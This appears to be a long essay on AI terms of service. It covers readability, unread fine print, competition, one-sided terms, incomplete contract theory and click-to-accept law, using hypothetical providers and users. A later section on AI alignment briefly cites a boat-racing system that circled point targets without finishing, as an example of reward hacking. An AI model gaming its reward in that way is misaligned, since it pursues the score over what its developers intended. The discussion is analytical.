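These tests only count words and syllables, so they miss much of what makes a contract difficult. The sentence "Heron offers its answers as is", for example, has six words and nine syllables, which gives it a score of 74, well above the minimum. But a reader has to know some law to realise that "as is" means Heron makes no promise about quality. A provider could therefore pass the test by shortening its sentences without helping its users understand the terms.

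Poor layout makes it harder to find the relevant clause. In *Messy Contracts*, Benoliel and Becher (2024) examined the sign-up contracts of the 100 most popular websites and found that they routinely lacked a table of contents and informative headings. This matters even to users who don't intend to read the whole contract but want to answer one question, such as who pays if an AI agent books the wrong flight.

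AI terms appear to be no easier to understand, judging by how often the annotators for Pandit and colleagues disagreed about what the terms contained. The annotators disagreed twice over the terms for Mistral's Le Chat and 24 times over those for Microsoft's Copilot. Mistral's terms may be clearer, but a different pair of annotators read each service's terms, so part of the gap may come from differences between the annotators. Pandit and colleagues also cite research by Tao and colleagues, which found that the privacy policies of 11 generative AI providers became longer and vaguer over time.

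There is some evidence that shorter terms help. In online experiments that Elshout and colleagues ran for the European Commission, published in 2016, shortening and simplifying a shop's terms led more people to read them and slightly improved their understanding. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which people who saw a 451-word policy on their screen looked at it for close to a minute. That is about half the time a careful reader would need, compared with a few per cent for NameDrop's terms.

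A contract that has to cover malware, copyright, agents and medical advice is hard to shorten without leaving something out. A provider can put a one-page summary on top of the full terms, but then it matters what the summary includes. If it explained how to cancel a subscription but omitted the liability cap, Ana could read it easily and still not know who pays if the model gets a dose wrong.

### What people think unread terms do

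Boilerplate that nobody reads at signing can still affect people before a dispute reaches court, because they often look at the terms for the first time after something has gone wrong. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of contracts that companies had obtained by deceiving the consumer. Clauses that people had ignored when signing still affected them once they discovered the deception. Consumers tend to think they are bound by what they signed, even when the seller lied to them about it.

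Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found a similar attitude in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (2014). Most people regard agreement to boilerplate as less meaningful than agreement to negotiated terms, yet they would hold a consumer to both and blame the person who clicked "I agree".

Suppose Carewell advertises its app as "safe for the whole family". After Leo's overdose, Ana opens the terms for the first time and finds that she used the app at her own risk and can claim no more than $100. A court might refuse to enforce either clause, or might treat the advertisement as misleading. But if Ana assumes the terms are enforceable, she won't ask a lawyer, and the clauses will protect Carewell even if a court would have rejected them.

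This gives providers a reason to keep doubtful clauses. It also affects safety, because complaints help a company learn what its product gets wrong. If the people with the most serious complaints conclude that they have no case, Carewell may hear less about dangerous answers than about billing errors. The experiments concern ordinary consumer contracts, so extending them to AI users is an inference, but there is no obvious reason AI users would be more confident about challenging a contract than other consumers.

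### Letting an AI read the terms

In the 2007 browsing data, two of the three shoppers who looked up licence terms downloaded a program called EULAlyzer to get a review of a particular licence. Today anyone can paste a contract into a chatbot and ask about its terms on refunds or injuries. The chatbot could cut the time Ana needs from 48 minutes to one or two and translate phrases such as "as is" into plain language.

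*Predicting Consumer Contracts* (Noam Kolt, 2022) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3 could answer yes-or-no questions about the terms of popular websites. The model answered many of them correctly, but its answers could change with the wording of the question. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and current models read long documents far better, so its error rate is weak evidence of what a chatbot would get wrong today.

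Some problems would remain even if the model read the terms perfectly. A user who pastes in only the main terms will get an answer that omits the usage policy and the rules for particular features. An accurate summary of a clause may also mislead her if it doesn't mention that a court might not enforce the clause. The summary could even reinforce the belief that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers describe, since "you can claim no more than $100" sounds more final than a paragraph of legal language.

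A ChatGPT summary of OpenAI's consumer terms is itself an AI output, so under those terms the user is responsible for checking it against the original. If the summary omits an exception, the written terms still apply. A provider could fix this by promising to honour its chatbot's explanation of its terms, which would also give it a good reason to make the explanation accurate.

A more basic problem is that people have to want to know what the terms say. Marotta-Wurgler concluded that shoppers ignored licences because they expected to gain little from reading them, and that making a licence easier to open would not change this. An AI summary removes most of the effort of reading, but it does not let Ana negotiate. Learning that Carewell caps its liability at $100 helps her mainly if she can find a comparable app with better terms.

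## Can competition keep terms fair when few people read them?

Ana may get better terms without finding a better app herself. If enough other customers compare terms and leave the companies with bad ones, Carewell will have to improve its terms for everyone to keep its customers. This is the informed-minority argument, and it is the best reason to think that a contract few people read could still be fair. It works well for prices. Someone who never compares supermarkets still pays less for milk because other people do. The argument is much less convincing for the clauses that determine who pays when an AI causes harm, because so few people choose a provider based on those clauses.

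### How careful shoppers could protect everyone

In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), law professor Alan Schwartz and economist Louis Wilde argued that lawmakers should ask whether enough people were comparing offers to make sellers compete. Lawmakers had tended to ask whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well.

Schwartz and Wilde's main example is a market for clothes dryers. Each dryer costs a shop $200 in variable costs, and the shop needs another $200 per dryer to cover fixed costs such as rent, so the competitive price is $400. Customers would pay up to $500. If one shop raises its price to $500, it earns $300 per dryer towards its fixed costs instead of $200, so it needs to keep only two-thirds of its customers to break even. Only customers who visit several shops will buy elsewhere, so the increase loses money if they make up more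 than a third of the total. Schwartz and Wilde cite a study in which 35% of people buying major appliances visited at least two shops, so this market could be competitive even if most customers knew only one price.

The same reasoning could apply to a warranty or a liability cap if three conditions hold. Enough buyers must compare the terms as well as the price. The seller must be unable to tell these buyers from the rest, or must find it too expensive to write them a separate contract. And these buyers must want roughly the same terms as everyone else.

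AI services probably fail the first condition by a wide margin, since no more than about two software shoppers in a thousand opened the licence. Schwartz and Wilde recognised that terms are harder to compare than prices and that some price shoppers would ignore them. They proposed a test for clauses in fine print and legal language. In a market like the one for dryers, decision-makers should presume that competition is not working for such a clause if more than a third of the people who compare prices ignore terms. Software licences easily fail this test, and AI terms almost certainly do too.

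The second condition is doubtful as well, because AI providers already separate their customers. A bank with its own lawyers buys access under commercial terms, and any improvement it negotiates does not help someone on a consumer plan. The third condition may also fail, because the few people who read AI terms may be looking for something other customers don't care about, such as whether the provider will train its models on their work. Schwartz and Wilde, however, saw no evidence that careful shoppers wanted different terms from other people.

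Schwartz later co-wrote *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, which accepts that consumers will not read their contracts. It proposes that sellers be allowed to enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they disclose them in a standard warning box.

### Competing on what buyers notice

The informed-minority argument also assumes that everyone else will buy whatever the seller offers. Korobkin (2003), in *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability*, points out that people who ignore a clause still look for a low price. A company that weakens the clause and cuts its price will attract them, so it has little reason to please an informed minority with a better clause if the higher price drives the uninformed majority away.

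Korobkin calls a feature salient if buyers weigh it when they choose a product. In one of his examples, a red widget costs $50 more to make than a white one, and buyers would pay $100 more for red if they thought about colour. If they look only at price, a company that makes red widgets will either sell none or lose $50 on each. The market ends up with white widgets, although buyers would be better off with red ones. Stronger competition doesn't help, because it puts more pressure on companies to save money on whatever buyers overlook. With a free chatbot, the savings might pay for higher usage limits instead of a lower price, but the incentive is the same.

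Korobkin cites research in which people choosing between products considered about five features. In a study of choices between houses, people chose equally well with five to ten features listed for each house, but made more mistakes with 15 or more. People choosing a chatbot also have its price, speed and quality of answers to consider, which leaves less attention for a liability cap. The cap also concerns an unlikely event, and people often treat small risks as zero. Korobkin suggests, more tentatively, that buyers may avoid thinking about such clauses because they dislike putting a price on their own safety.

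If he is right, telling people about a clause will often achieve little. Ana could initial every paragraph of Carewell's terms and still choose the app for its price and reviews. The distinction between notice and salience had some influence on legal reform. According to McCoy (2025), the drafters of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a summary of US law, organised early versions around salience because they thought notice was meaningless when virtually nobody reads boilerplate.

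Buyers can start to notice terms, though. In the late 1950s American carmakers put their standard warranty in fine print, but in the 1960s they began to compete on warranty coverage. Schwartz and Wilde use this example to warn against regulating terms too early.

I doubt that liability caps will follow the same path.

Many car owners use their warranty, but few chatbot users will ever sue the provider. Korobkin adds that a company advertising generous legal rights may attract the customers most likely to use them. It would also be educating its rivals' customers at its own expense. AI providers have publicised one legal protection, against copyright claims, but Newman and Sawicki found that, contrary to this messaging, the terms of high-profile providers did not extend it to ordinary users.

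### A filter that costs $5

Suppose Heron's chatbot causes an average of $100 of harm per user each year. Heron could install a filter that halves the harm. Users could instead check the answers themselves, but that takes a lot of work and would prevent only a tenth of the harm.

| Precaution | Yearly cost per user | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Heron installs a filter | $5 | $50 | $55 |
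| Users check the answers | $50 | $90 | $140 |

The filter produces a net gain of $45 and checking produces a net loss of $40, so Heron should install the filter regardless of who bears the remaining harm.

Now suppose that the terms leave the whole loss with users. Heron charges $200 a year without the filter, and a rival called Kestrel charges $205 with it. Users who know the terms and the risk will add the expected harm to the price, so Heron will cost them $300 in total and Kestrel $255. They will switch to Kestrel, and Heron will have to install the filter to win them back, so competition protects them even though the contract leaves them with the loss.

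Users who look only at the price will choose Heron. Kestrel then has to drop its filter to compete, and every user bears a total cost of $300 instead of $255. Users won't make up for the missing filter by checking, because checking costs more than it saves. If Heron had to pay for the harm, it would install the filter even if nobody read the terms, because spending $5 would save it $50.

Competition could work without users knowing the exact risk. The filter is worth $5 to anyone who expects at least $10 of harm a year, a tenth of the true figure. But users would also have to believe that the filter works and realise that the loss falls on them. Someone who assumes that Heron would compensate her has much less reason to pay extra.

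Not every user would need to know, either. If Heron earns $80 per user after running costs, and removing the filter raises this to $85, the change loses money if more than about 6% of users leave. This threshold is far below the one-third for dryers because Heron gains so little per user by removing the filter. But if only 0.2% leave, their departure costs Heron about 17 cents per original user, while removing the filter saves $5.

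### One-sided terms as a shield

Many companies treat customers better than their terms require, though the example has so far assumed they don't. Bebchuk and Posner (2006) argue in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* that harsh terms can even benefit customers, by protecting companies from people who would abuse more generous ones.

Hotels, for example, often let guests leave a little late without charging them for another day. If the contract promised this to anyone with a good reason, a guest could stay until evening and argue that their reason was good enough. A strict rule lets the hotel forgive honest guests and charge the others. The hotel is unlikely to misuse this power because it has a reputation to protect, whereas a guest who behaves badly can book somewhere else next time.

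Bebchuk's book contract with Harvard University Press let the publisher print the book without his corrections if he returned the proofs late. He and his co-author noticed the clause and asked to change it, but the publisher refused. They signed anyway. When they returned the proofs slightly late, the publisher waited for their corrections.

A hypothetical example shows why both sides might prefer such an arrangement. Suppose 100 customers ask for a refund that costs the company $20 each. The product failed for 70 of them, and each of these values the refund at $50. The other 30 have already had full use of the product, and each values the refund at $5. If the contract entitles everyone to a refund, customers receive $3,650 in benefits and the company spends $2,000, for a net gain of $1,650. If the company can refuse the other 30 and does, the benefits fall to $3,500 but the cost falls to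 $1,400, so the net gain rises to $2,100. Competition should lead the company to pass some of this gain on to customers through lower prices.

Bebchuk and Posner conclude that courts should enforce one-sided terms in such markets unless there is evidence of fraud. They also oppose treating a company's usual generosity as an implied promise, because the company could then no longer refuse people who abuse that generosity.

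This is a good argument for some AI terms. If Heron promised to pay for every wrong answer, some people would provoke errors or pretend to have relied on them, and Heron could not easily prove that they had. The argument is weaker for serious injuries, because hardly anyone would take an overdose to collect damages, and courts have long experience of deciding whether an injury is real and what caused it.

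Bebchuk and Posner limit their argument to markets in which companies sell repeatedly and consumers have good information about how those companies behave. They suggest testing whether it applies by looking at how often a company enforces its harsh terms. A company that uses them to protect itself will enforce them only in exceptional cases, while one that exploits its customers' ignorance will enforce them almost every time. This is hard to check for AI providers, because a provider that compensates a user doesn't have to tell anyone else.

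### When reputation would fail

Online ratings have made reputation more powerful. Arbel (2024) describes how rankings, reviews and stars help strangers do business. Such ratings should work reasonably well for an AI agent that keeps booking the wrong flights, since users will notice the mistakes and know whom to blame.

Reviews work badly for rare harms. If one dose question in 100,000 leads to an injury, as assumed earlier, and 1,000 people review an app after asking it ten dose questions each, there is about a 90% chance that none of them has seen an injury. The app could have an excellent rating and still be much more dangerous than a rival with a drug database.

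Other harms stay hidden even from the person who suffers them. Economists use the term "credence quality" for something a customer cannot judge even after buying, such as whether a car needed the repair a garage made. Schwartz and Wilde note that models like theirs do not cover such qualities. Much AI advice has credence qualities. For example, a patient whose chatbot missed an early symptom may never learn that a better answer was possible.

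People can also blame the wrong company. After Leo's overdose, his parents might blame Carewell, whose name is on the app, without knowing that Heron supplied the model. Carewell could switch to another provider, but it would first have to work out whether the model, Carewell's instructions or Ana's question was at fault.

Korobkin also notes that a company can quietly compensate the customers who complain loudest and hold everyone else to the contract. This protects its reputation, but the benefit goes to persistent customers, who do not necessarily have the best claims. Ana, who read the $100 cap and assumed that she had no case, would get nothing. The company may even be glad to lose a customer who complains, if it expects more disputes.

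### The evidence from software licences

Friedrich Kessler worried about standard forms partly because of market power. If he was right, companies with little competition should have harsher terms. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler tested this in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (2008), using 647 software licences from many parts of the industry. She scored each licence on how far its clauses favoured the buyer or the seller, compared with the rules US sales law applies when a contract doesn't cover an issue. Companies in concentrated markets offered much the same terms as those with many competitors, and large market shares made little difference either.

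The similarity between the two groups suggests that monopoly doesn't make terms worse, but it doesn't show that competition keeps them fair, because it fits two theories. Standard economics predicts that a monopolist will offer the terms informed buyers want and take its extra profit through the price. If Korobkin is right, companies will offer poor terms with or without competition when buyers ignore them. Marotta-Wurgler's earlier work on the same licences found that nearly all favoured the seller overall. That fits Korobkin's account, although Bebchuk and Posner could interpret it as a sign that software companies need protection from their customers.

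She also examined whether companies used worse terms when buyers could not see them before paying. *Are "Pay Now, Terms Later" Contracts Worse for Buyers?* (2009) compared licences shown only after payment with ones available before purchase, and found that the delayed licences were no harsher on average. If enough shoppers had been comparing licences, the visible ones should have been better. The companies chose when to show their terms, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, but it agrees with her later finding that requiring a click added very few readers.

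### Is there anything to shop for?

Even users who read the terms carefully would find little choice on the clauses that matter most for safety, because the terms for nearly all AI tools exclude warranties and whole categories of damages. The terms vary more in how users can bring a claim. Arbitration clauses are far from universal, though Newman and Sawicki found that the terms for a substantial majority of tools require users to pursue disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction.

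The differences don't always favor the same provider. Anthropic requires individuals to indemnify it and OpenAI doesn't, but Anthropic keeps disputes out of arbitration. A user would have to decide which of these unlikely problems worried her more, and allow for the provider's power to change its terms after she had chosen.

Companies could use similar terms because the industry has found the best arrangement, but Korobkin explains that they could also do so because customers don't look at them. He once complained to a credit card company about a clause in its fine print. A representative told him that she had never heard that complaint and that all the major companies used the same clause. When customers expect every company to use the same clause, even those who care about it stop comparing, so a company that improves it gains almost nothing.

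AI tools could change this by making comparison much easier. Korobkin's argument depends on the limits of human attention, and a program that helps people choose a service can weigh 50 features as easily as five. In the filter example, Heron would have to respond once about 6% of its users followed such a program's advice. But the program would need reliable information on how often each service causes harm, which the terms do not contain. At least one provider would also have to offer better terms for the program to recommend.

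## Who should decide what the contract could not foresee?

A program that compares AI terms can only compare what they contain today. No contract covers everything that might happen later, and economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. AI terms mostly give the provider the power to fill the gaps, through vague usage rules and unilateral modification clauses, which appear in the terms of nearly every tool in Newman and Sawicki's sample.

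A residual control right is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Economists have asked since the 1980s who should hold it, and Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for work on such questions. Under their theory, providers have a good case for controlling their models, but a much weaker one for rewriting the clauses that determine who pays for harm.

### Why contracts have gaps

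Even a simple sales contract that looks complete can leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The buyer surely didn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller didn't mean to promise delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop.

Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the problem. A company that wrote chatbot terms in early 2023 was unlikely to include rules for agents that spend their users' money, since hardly anyone had such an agent.

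Other gaps exist because closing them would take too much work. Carewell might want its contract with Heron to list every question that a pharmacist must review. With 1,000 medicines, five age groups and ten common health conditions, the list would have 50,000 entries. The two companies would probably write "high-risk medical questions" instead and argue later about which questions that covers.

A third problem is that the parties may both know something they could not prove to a court. After an update, Carewell's staff may notice that Heron's model has become careless about doses, and Heron's engineers may privately agree. To prove it, Carewell would need a fair sample of answers from before and after the update, but Heron may have shut down the old model. A promise to keep the model "as careful as it is now" would therefore be hard to enforce. Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete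 Contracts* that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did.

Companies also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more in a year and prefer to renegotiate then. Or one side may keep quiet about a risk to avoid revealing what it knows. For example, if Heron proposed a clause about dosing errors, Carewell would want to know how many there had been.

### What control does to investment

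Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights, which cover everything else. They defined owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book and later wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention. The printer decides whether to print it because the printer owns the press.

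If the extra copies are worth printing, the two can still make a new deal. In Grossman and Hart's model, they always do. Control matters because it affects what each side is willing to invest before that deal. The model has four steps:

1. Two firms sign a contract. It can settle who controls which assets, but not the decisions that will matter later.
2. Each firm's manager makes an investment that the contract cannot require, because it is too complex to describe or because a court could not verify it.
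3. The future becomes clear, and the firms can now describe the decisions they face. They renegotiate at no cost and choose whatever produces the most for the two of them together.
4. Each manager gets what he would have had without a new deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

The decision in the third step is always efficient, but the investments usually aren't. The return that a manager expects from investing a little more is:

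½ × (what it adds if there is no new deal) + ½ × (what it adds if there is one)

The talks never fail in this model, but half of the manager's incentive depends on what would happen if they did. Suppose Carewell could spend $30,000 to build a set of tests for the dosing errors that Heron's model tends to make. The tests would be worth $50,000 to Carewell if it kept using the model, but nothing if it had to switch to another one. Carewell expects to keep only half of the $50,000 after bargaining with Heron, so it doesn't build the tests, and more dosing errors reach people like Ana.

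Giving one firm more control improves its position if the talks fail, so it invests more and the other firm invests less. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should control everything when its investment matters much more than the other's. If both investments matter, each firm should usually keep control of its own assets. They add, however, that a firm with all the control may invest too much.

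Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to groups of people. Their example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine that is worth 240 to the customer and useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to share the 240 with both of them and would get 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper gets no share because he is easy to replace, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

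The customer should own the yacht even though he invests nothing, because the chef's skill is worthless without the customer. Hart and Moore proved more generally that if only one person invests, that person should own all the assets, and that anyone indispensable to an asset should own it.

Insurance sales provide some evidence. An agent works hard to find clients who will stay, and earns much of the reward when they renew. If the insurer owns the client list, it can later raise prices or cut service, and the agent loses those renewals. An agent who owns the list can take the clients to another insurer. Grossman and Hart therefore expected agents to own the list more often where renewals depend on the agent's effort. About 65% of property and casualty premiums came through agents who owned their lists, compared with about 12% in life insurance, where clients switch less. The two kinds of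 insurance differ in other ways too, so the gap supports the theory only modestly.

A firm that builds a product on another company's AI model is in much the same position as the agent. The firm works to attract customers, and the provider can then change what those customers get.

### A $100,000 app

Carewell spends $100,000 building its app on Heron's model. The app is worth $150,000 under Heron's present terms. If Carewell has to switch providers, it must rebuild parts of the app and will lose some customers, so the app will be worth only $70,000.

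After Carewell has spent the money, Heron announces new terms that would make the app worthless unless Carewell leaves or reaches a deal. Staying together is worth $80,000 more than separating, and the companies bargain over that amount.

| What happens | Carewell keeps | Carewell's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Heron leaves the terms alone | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Heron changes the terms and they split the $80,000 equally | $110,000 | $10,000 |
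| Heron changes the terms and takes all $80,000 | $70,000 | −$30,000 |

Economists call this hold-up. By the time of the talks, Carewell cannot get its $100,000 back, so it will accept any deal that leaves it with more than $70,000. But Carewell can foresee this before it spends anything. It needs at least $30,000 of the $80,000 to break even, so if it expects Heron to take all of it, it won't build the app. Heron loses too, because without the app it gets no share of the $80,000.

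A firm can also protect itself by depending less on the other party. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant whose owner could save on transport by building it next to a coal mine. The mine's owner could then supply coal with more ash, which is cheap to dig but expensive to burn, and charge extra for better coal. The plant's owner may therefore prefer a site halfway between several mines, even though transporting coal there costs more.

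Carewell could similarly build its app to run on two providers' models. Suppose this raises the cost to $120,000 but leaves the app worth $140,000 if Carewell has to switch. Heron can now threaten only $10,000 of the app's value. If they split that $10,000 equally, Carewell keeps $145,000 and makes a profit of $25,000 instead of $10,000. But it has spent $20,000 only to protect itself from its supplier, and that money could have paid for most of the dosing tests.

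Game studios faced this problem in September 2023, when Unity, whose software many of them build on, announced a new fee for each installation of a game. The fee would have applied to games already on sale, which studios couldn't easily move to other software. After an outcry, Unity exempted existing games within two weeks, and it abandoned the fee for games a year later. Concern for its reputation restrained Unity, but the fee was easy to notice and the people it affected were well organised. A lower liability cap would have attracted much less attention.

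### Could the parties have written a better contract?

One part of the hold-up story is odd. Carewell holds back because it foresees that it could lose up to $80,000, so it could presumably write a contract about that loss, even without knowing what Heron will change.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, turned this into a formal objection to the whole theory. They argued that parties who can estimate their future payoffs can put those payoffs in the contract and fill in the physical details once they know them. Each side may gain by lying about those details, so economists have designed procedures to encourage honest reports. In the one that Maskin and Tirole use as an example, both parties do best by telling the truth, because a party pays a fine if the other side challenges its report, but a challenger who turns out to be wrong pays twice as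 much to an outsider.

Maskin and Tirole proved that, for a broad class of models, the inability to describe future events doesn't limit what rational parties can achieve if they can commit not to renegotiate. Renegotiation causes trouble because the two parties would rather split a fine than pay it to an outsider, so the party facing a valid challenge might gain by making the challenge fail. They showed that a fine of random size could solve this problem in typical models if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse.

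Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answered with a model meant to give the theory the rigorous basis its critics found missing. In that model, the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, and when the future is complex enough, the best contract they can write is hardly better than none. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether people can bind themselves not to make a new deal that both would prefer. This is difficult in practice because courts generally let parties change a contract when both agree.

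According to a VoxEU commentary, the objection turned Hart's later research away from residual control. But in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) still considered the theory's lessons about ownership "valuable and interesting". Maskin and Tirole also accepted that the costs of foreseeing and describing events matter in practice, and thought the theory needed a better account of people who are not fully rational.

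Consumers who accept AI terms are a clear example of such people. Someone who spends no time on a liability clause will not take part in a system of reports, challenges and fines. For consumer terms, the objection is mostly a mathematical problem.

It has more practical value for Carewell. Heron could promise to pay $30,000 if a change of terms ever drives Carewell away. Carewell would then recover its $100,000 even in the worst case, and neither company would have to predict what the change might be.

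### Changing the terms after the user has accepted

The theory supports giving the provider control. Heron's investment in testing and monitoring its model affects every customer, while Carewell's investment mainly affects its own app. Heron is also hard to replace, since nobody else can retrain the model or see how it behaves across all its users. If people discover how to get the model to explain how to make a poison, Heron will probably find out before any single customer does, and it shouldn't need permission from millions of users to stop this.

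Vague usage rules have a similar defence. A rule against "harmful" uses covers dangers nobody has thought of, and it doesn't give a would-be poisoner a list of what is still allowed. Economists have also found that parties may sensibly leave out details they could have specified, if strict rules on those details would encourage bad behaviour elsewhere.

But Heron can do much of this without changing the contract. It owns the model, so it can add a filter or switch off a feature unless it has promised not to. A unilateral modification clause also gives it power over the promises it has already made. In Grossman and Hart's model, a party keeps its specific rights until it agrees to give them up, usually in return for payment, but under an unlimited modification clause Heron can end Carewell's specific rights whenever it wants.

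This is a good reason to treat changes that fill gaps in the contract differently from changes to terms it had already settled. When scammers start using AI to imitate the voices of their victims' relatives over the phone, a new rule against it fills a gap. Reducing a liability cap from $1 million to $100 changes a settled term, perhaps after the customer has come to depend on the product.

*The Law of Contract Modifications* describes a puzzle about changes to contracts in general. Courts have a reason to distrust them, because one side may have extorted the change, and a reason to respect them, because the parties are the best judges of their own interests. The paper is about changes that both sides accept. When a provider changes the terms alone, the reason for distrust remains, but the other side hasn't judged whether the change serves its interests.

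Companies also use their power to amend terms when there is no emergency. *The Shadow Terms* finds that they regularly use it to change procedural terms, such as those on arbitration and class actions. A new danger may justify adding a usage rule overnight, but it is hard to think of a danger that would require users to give up class actions.

Vague rules can shift power even when the wording stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A court may have the final say on whether Carewell's use of a model was "harmful". But Heron sees the logs and can suspend the account immediately, and Carewell may lose its customers before a judge hears the case.

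Unlike Carewell, Ana can't renegotiate, because Heron will not offer her a private deal. The efficient bargain in the third step of Grossman and Hart's model therefore never takes place. In principle, her freedom to leave limits what Heron can impose. If moving her saved conversations and learning a new chatbot would be as bad for her as losing $20, she will leave when a change is worse for her than that. But this limit applies only to changes she notices, and she is unlikely to notice a new clause.

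Control can shift between parties as circumstances change. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, in which investors often gained control of a start-up if it performed badly, while founders kept or gained control if it did well. AI terms could similarly let a provider restrict a dangerous use immediately but require it to give advance notice, or get real consent, before moving losses onto its users. EU law already limits modification clauses in consumer contracts.

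### Should the party in control bear the loss?

The theory is about who should decide, so an argument that providers should have control needs an extra premise to show that they should also pay when something goes wrong. Hart and Moore explicitly separate control over an asset from the right to the profits it earns. The two often go together, but a contract can give them to different people, and it can also assign losses to someone other than the person in control. The theory also covers only the benefits to the contracting parties, so an agreement could be ideal for Heron and Carewell and still be terrible for Leo.

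The best argument for the premise comes from the earlier filter example. Heron has more reason to install a $5 filter if it has to pay for the harm the filter would prevent.

In Grossman and Hart's model, Heron wouldn't need to be liable, because the users would offer to pay for the filter and everyone would be better off. Real users can't do this, because few know that the filter is missing, and millions of them could not negotiate together even if they knew. This makes the premise more convincing for consumer terms than for a contract between two large companies, which can at least talk to each other.

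It does not hold for every loss, though. People who deliberately misuse a model should be the first to answer for it, and honest users can prevent some losses themselves. They might check a hotel booking less carefully if the provider refunded every mistake, though few parents would be careless with a child's medicine because somebody else would pay the hospital bill.

A broad version of the premise could make AI less safe. Suppose Heron discovers a dangerous feature in its model. Leaving the feature on would cause $200,000 of harm to outsiders, but most of them would never trace the harm to Heron, so it expects to pay only $50,000. Turning it off would cost Carewell $80,000 in lost business. If Heron has to compensate its customers for every change, it will save money by leaving the feature on, even though the harm to outsiders exceeds Carewell's loss by $120,000.

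A narrower premise avoids these problems. A provider that reserves a decision for itself should bear the harm the decision causes to people who could neither bargain over it nor protect themselves. Heron would pay for injuries that the $5 filter would have prevented, but it wouldn't cover Carewell's lost profits after turning off a dangerous feature. This premise is still a judgement about fairness and incentives, and incomplete contract theory does not prove it.

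### How courts and customs fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, used incomplete contracts to explain a problem in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by scoring its behaviour with a rule called the reward function. They want high scores to mean good behaviour, but they can't anticipate every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle targets that earned points, without finishing the race.

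Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions go wrong for many of the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers can't think of everything, and thorough design is expensive. Developers leave out what they don't yet know how to teach, just as the parties to a contract leave out what a court could not verify. Some designers also plan to improve the reward later, as companies plan to renegotiate. Mistakes in a reward function are therefore routine and mostly unavoidable, however good the engineers are.

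"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a human worker, each rewarded for every box carried across a room. One day there is a vase in the way. Neither the robot's reward function nor the worker's contract covers vases. The robot knocks the vase over, but the worker walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. Courts and social customs have in effect added a term to her contract.

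A longer list of rules would not solve the robot's problem. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contained urgently needed medical equipment, and wrong again if the patients considered the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation.

Their paper is about how developers should design AI systems and doesn't discuss who should pay when a chatbot harms someone, but its account of human contracts is still relevant to terms of service. They argue that people can accept an incomplete contract because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps. If a contract doesn't mention dosing errors, Heron may still owe Ana something, because a court might find an implied duty of care.

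Providers use warranty disclaimers and entire-agreement clauses to try to stop courts from filling gaps in the contract with implied terms. A modification clause then lets the provider fill the gaps itself. Every contract has gaps, so someone should be able to fill them, but that does not justify choosing the provider, which gains from the answer.

Courts can't settle every case either, because they often lack the information, as Scott notes, and the customs they would normally consult are still forming. Nearly everyone agrees that a worker should walk around a vase, but there is no similar agreement on how carefully Ana should check a chatbot's answer, or on what an agent should do when its instructions don't cover a situation.

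More detailed contracts can also backfire. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs with several tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A contract that fines Heron for downtime but not for wrong answers could similarly lead Heron to move engineers from accuracy to uptime.

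The comparison between workers and AI systems also fails when it comes to penalties. A worker who breaks the vase can pay for it out of her wages. An AI agent has no wages, so even if everyone agreed that it had broken an implied rule, a court would still have to decide whether the provider, the business customer or the user should pay.

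## When does a click bind the user?

A court can use a provider's terms to decide who should pay for an AI system's mistake only if the user accepted those terms. In the United States, she can accept them without reading them, because a contract forms online if the provider gives reasonable notice of its terms and the user then does something that shows agreement, such as clicking a button. The contract is hard to escape afterwards because courts rarely find a term unfair enough to strike out, and many contracts assign that objection to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. Children have an additional way to escape the contract, but recent decisions in California have narrowed it.

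### Notice and a click

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and many of the leading online cases apply California law. Whether a click binds the user depends largely on how the page looks.

| Type | What the user sees | What counts as agreeing | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickwrap | A link to the terms and a box to tick | Ticking the box | Binding |
| Sign-in wrap | A notice near a button, such as "By clicking Sign Up, you agree to our terms" | Clicking the button | Depends on the design |
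| Browsewrap | A link somewhere on the page, often at the bottom | Using the site | Not binding, unless the user knew about the terms |

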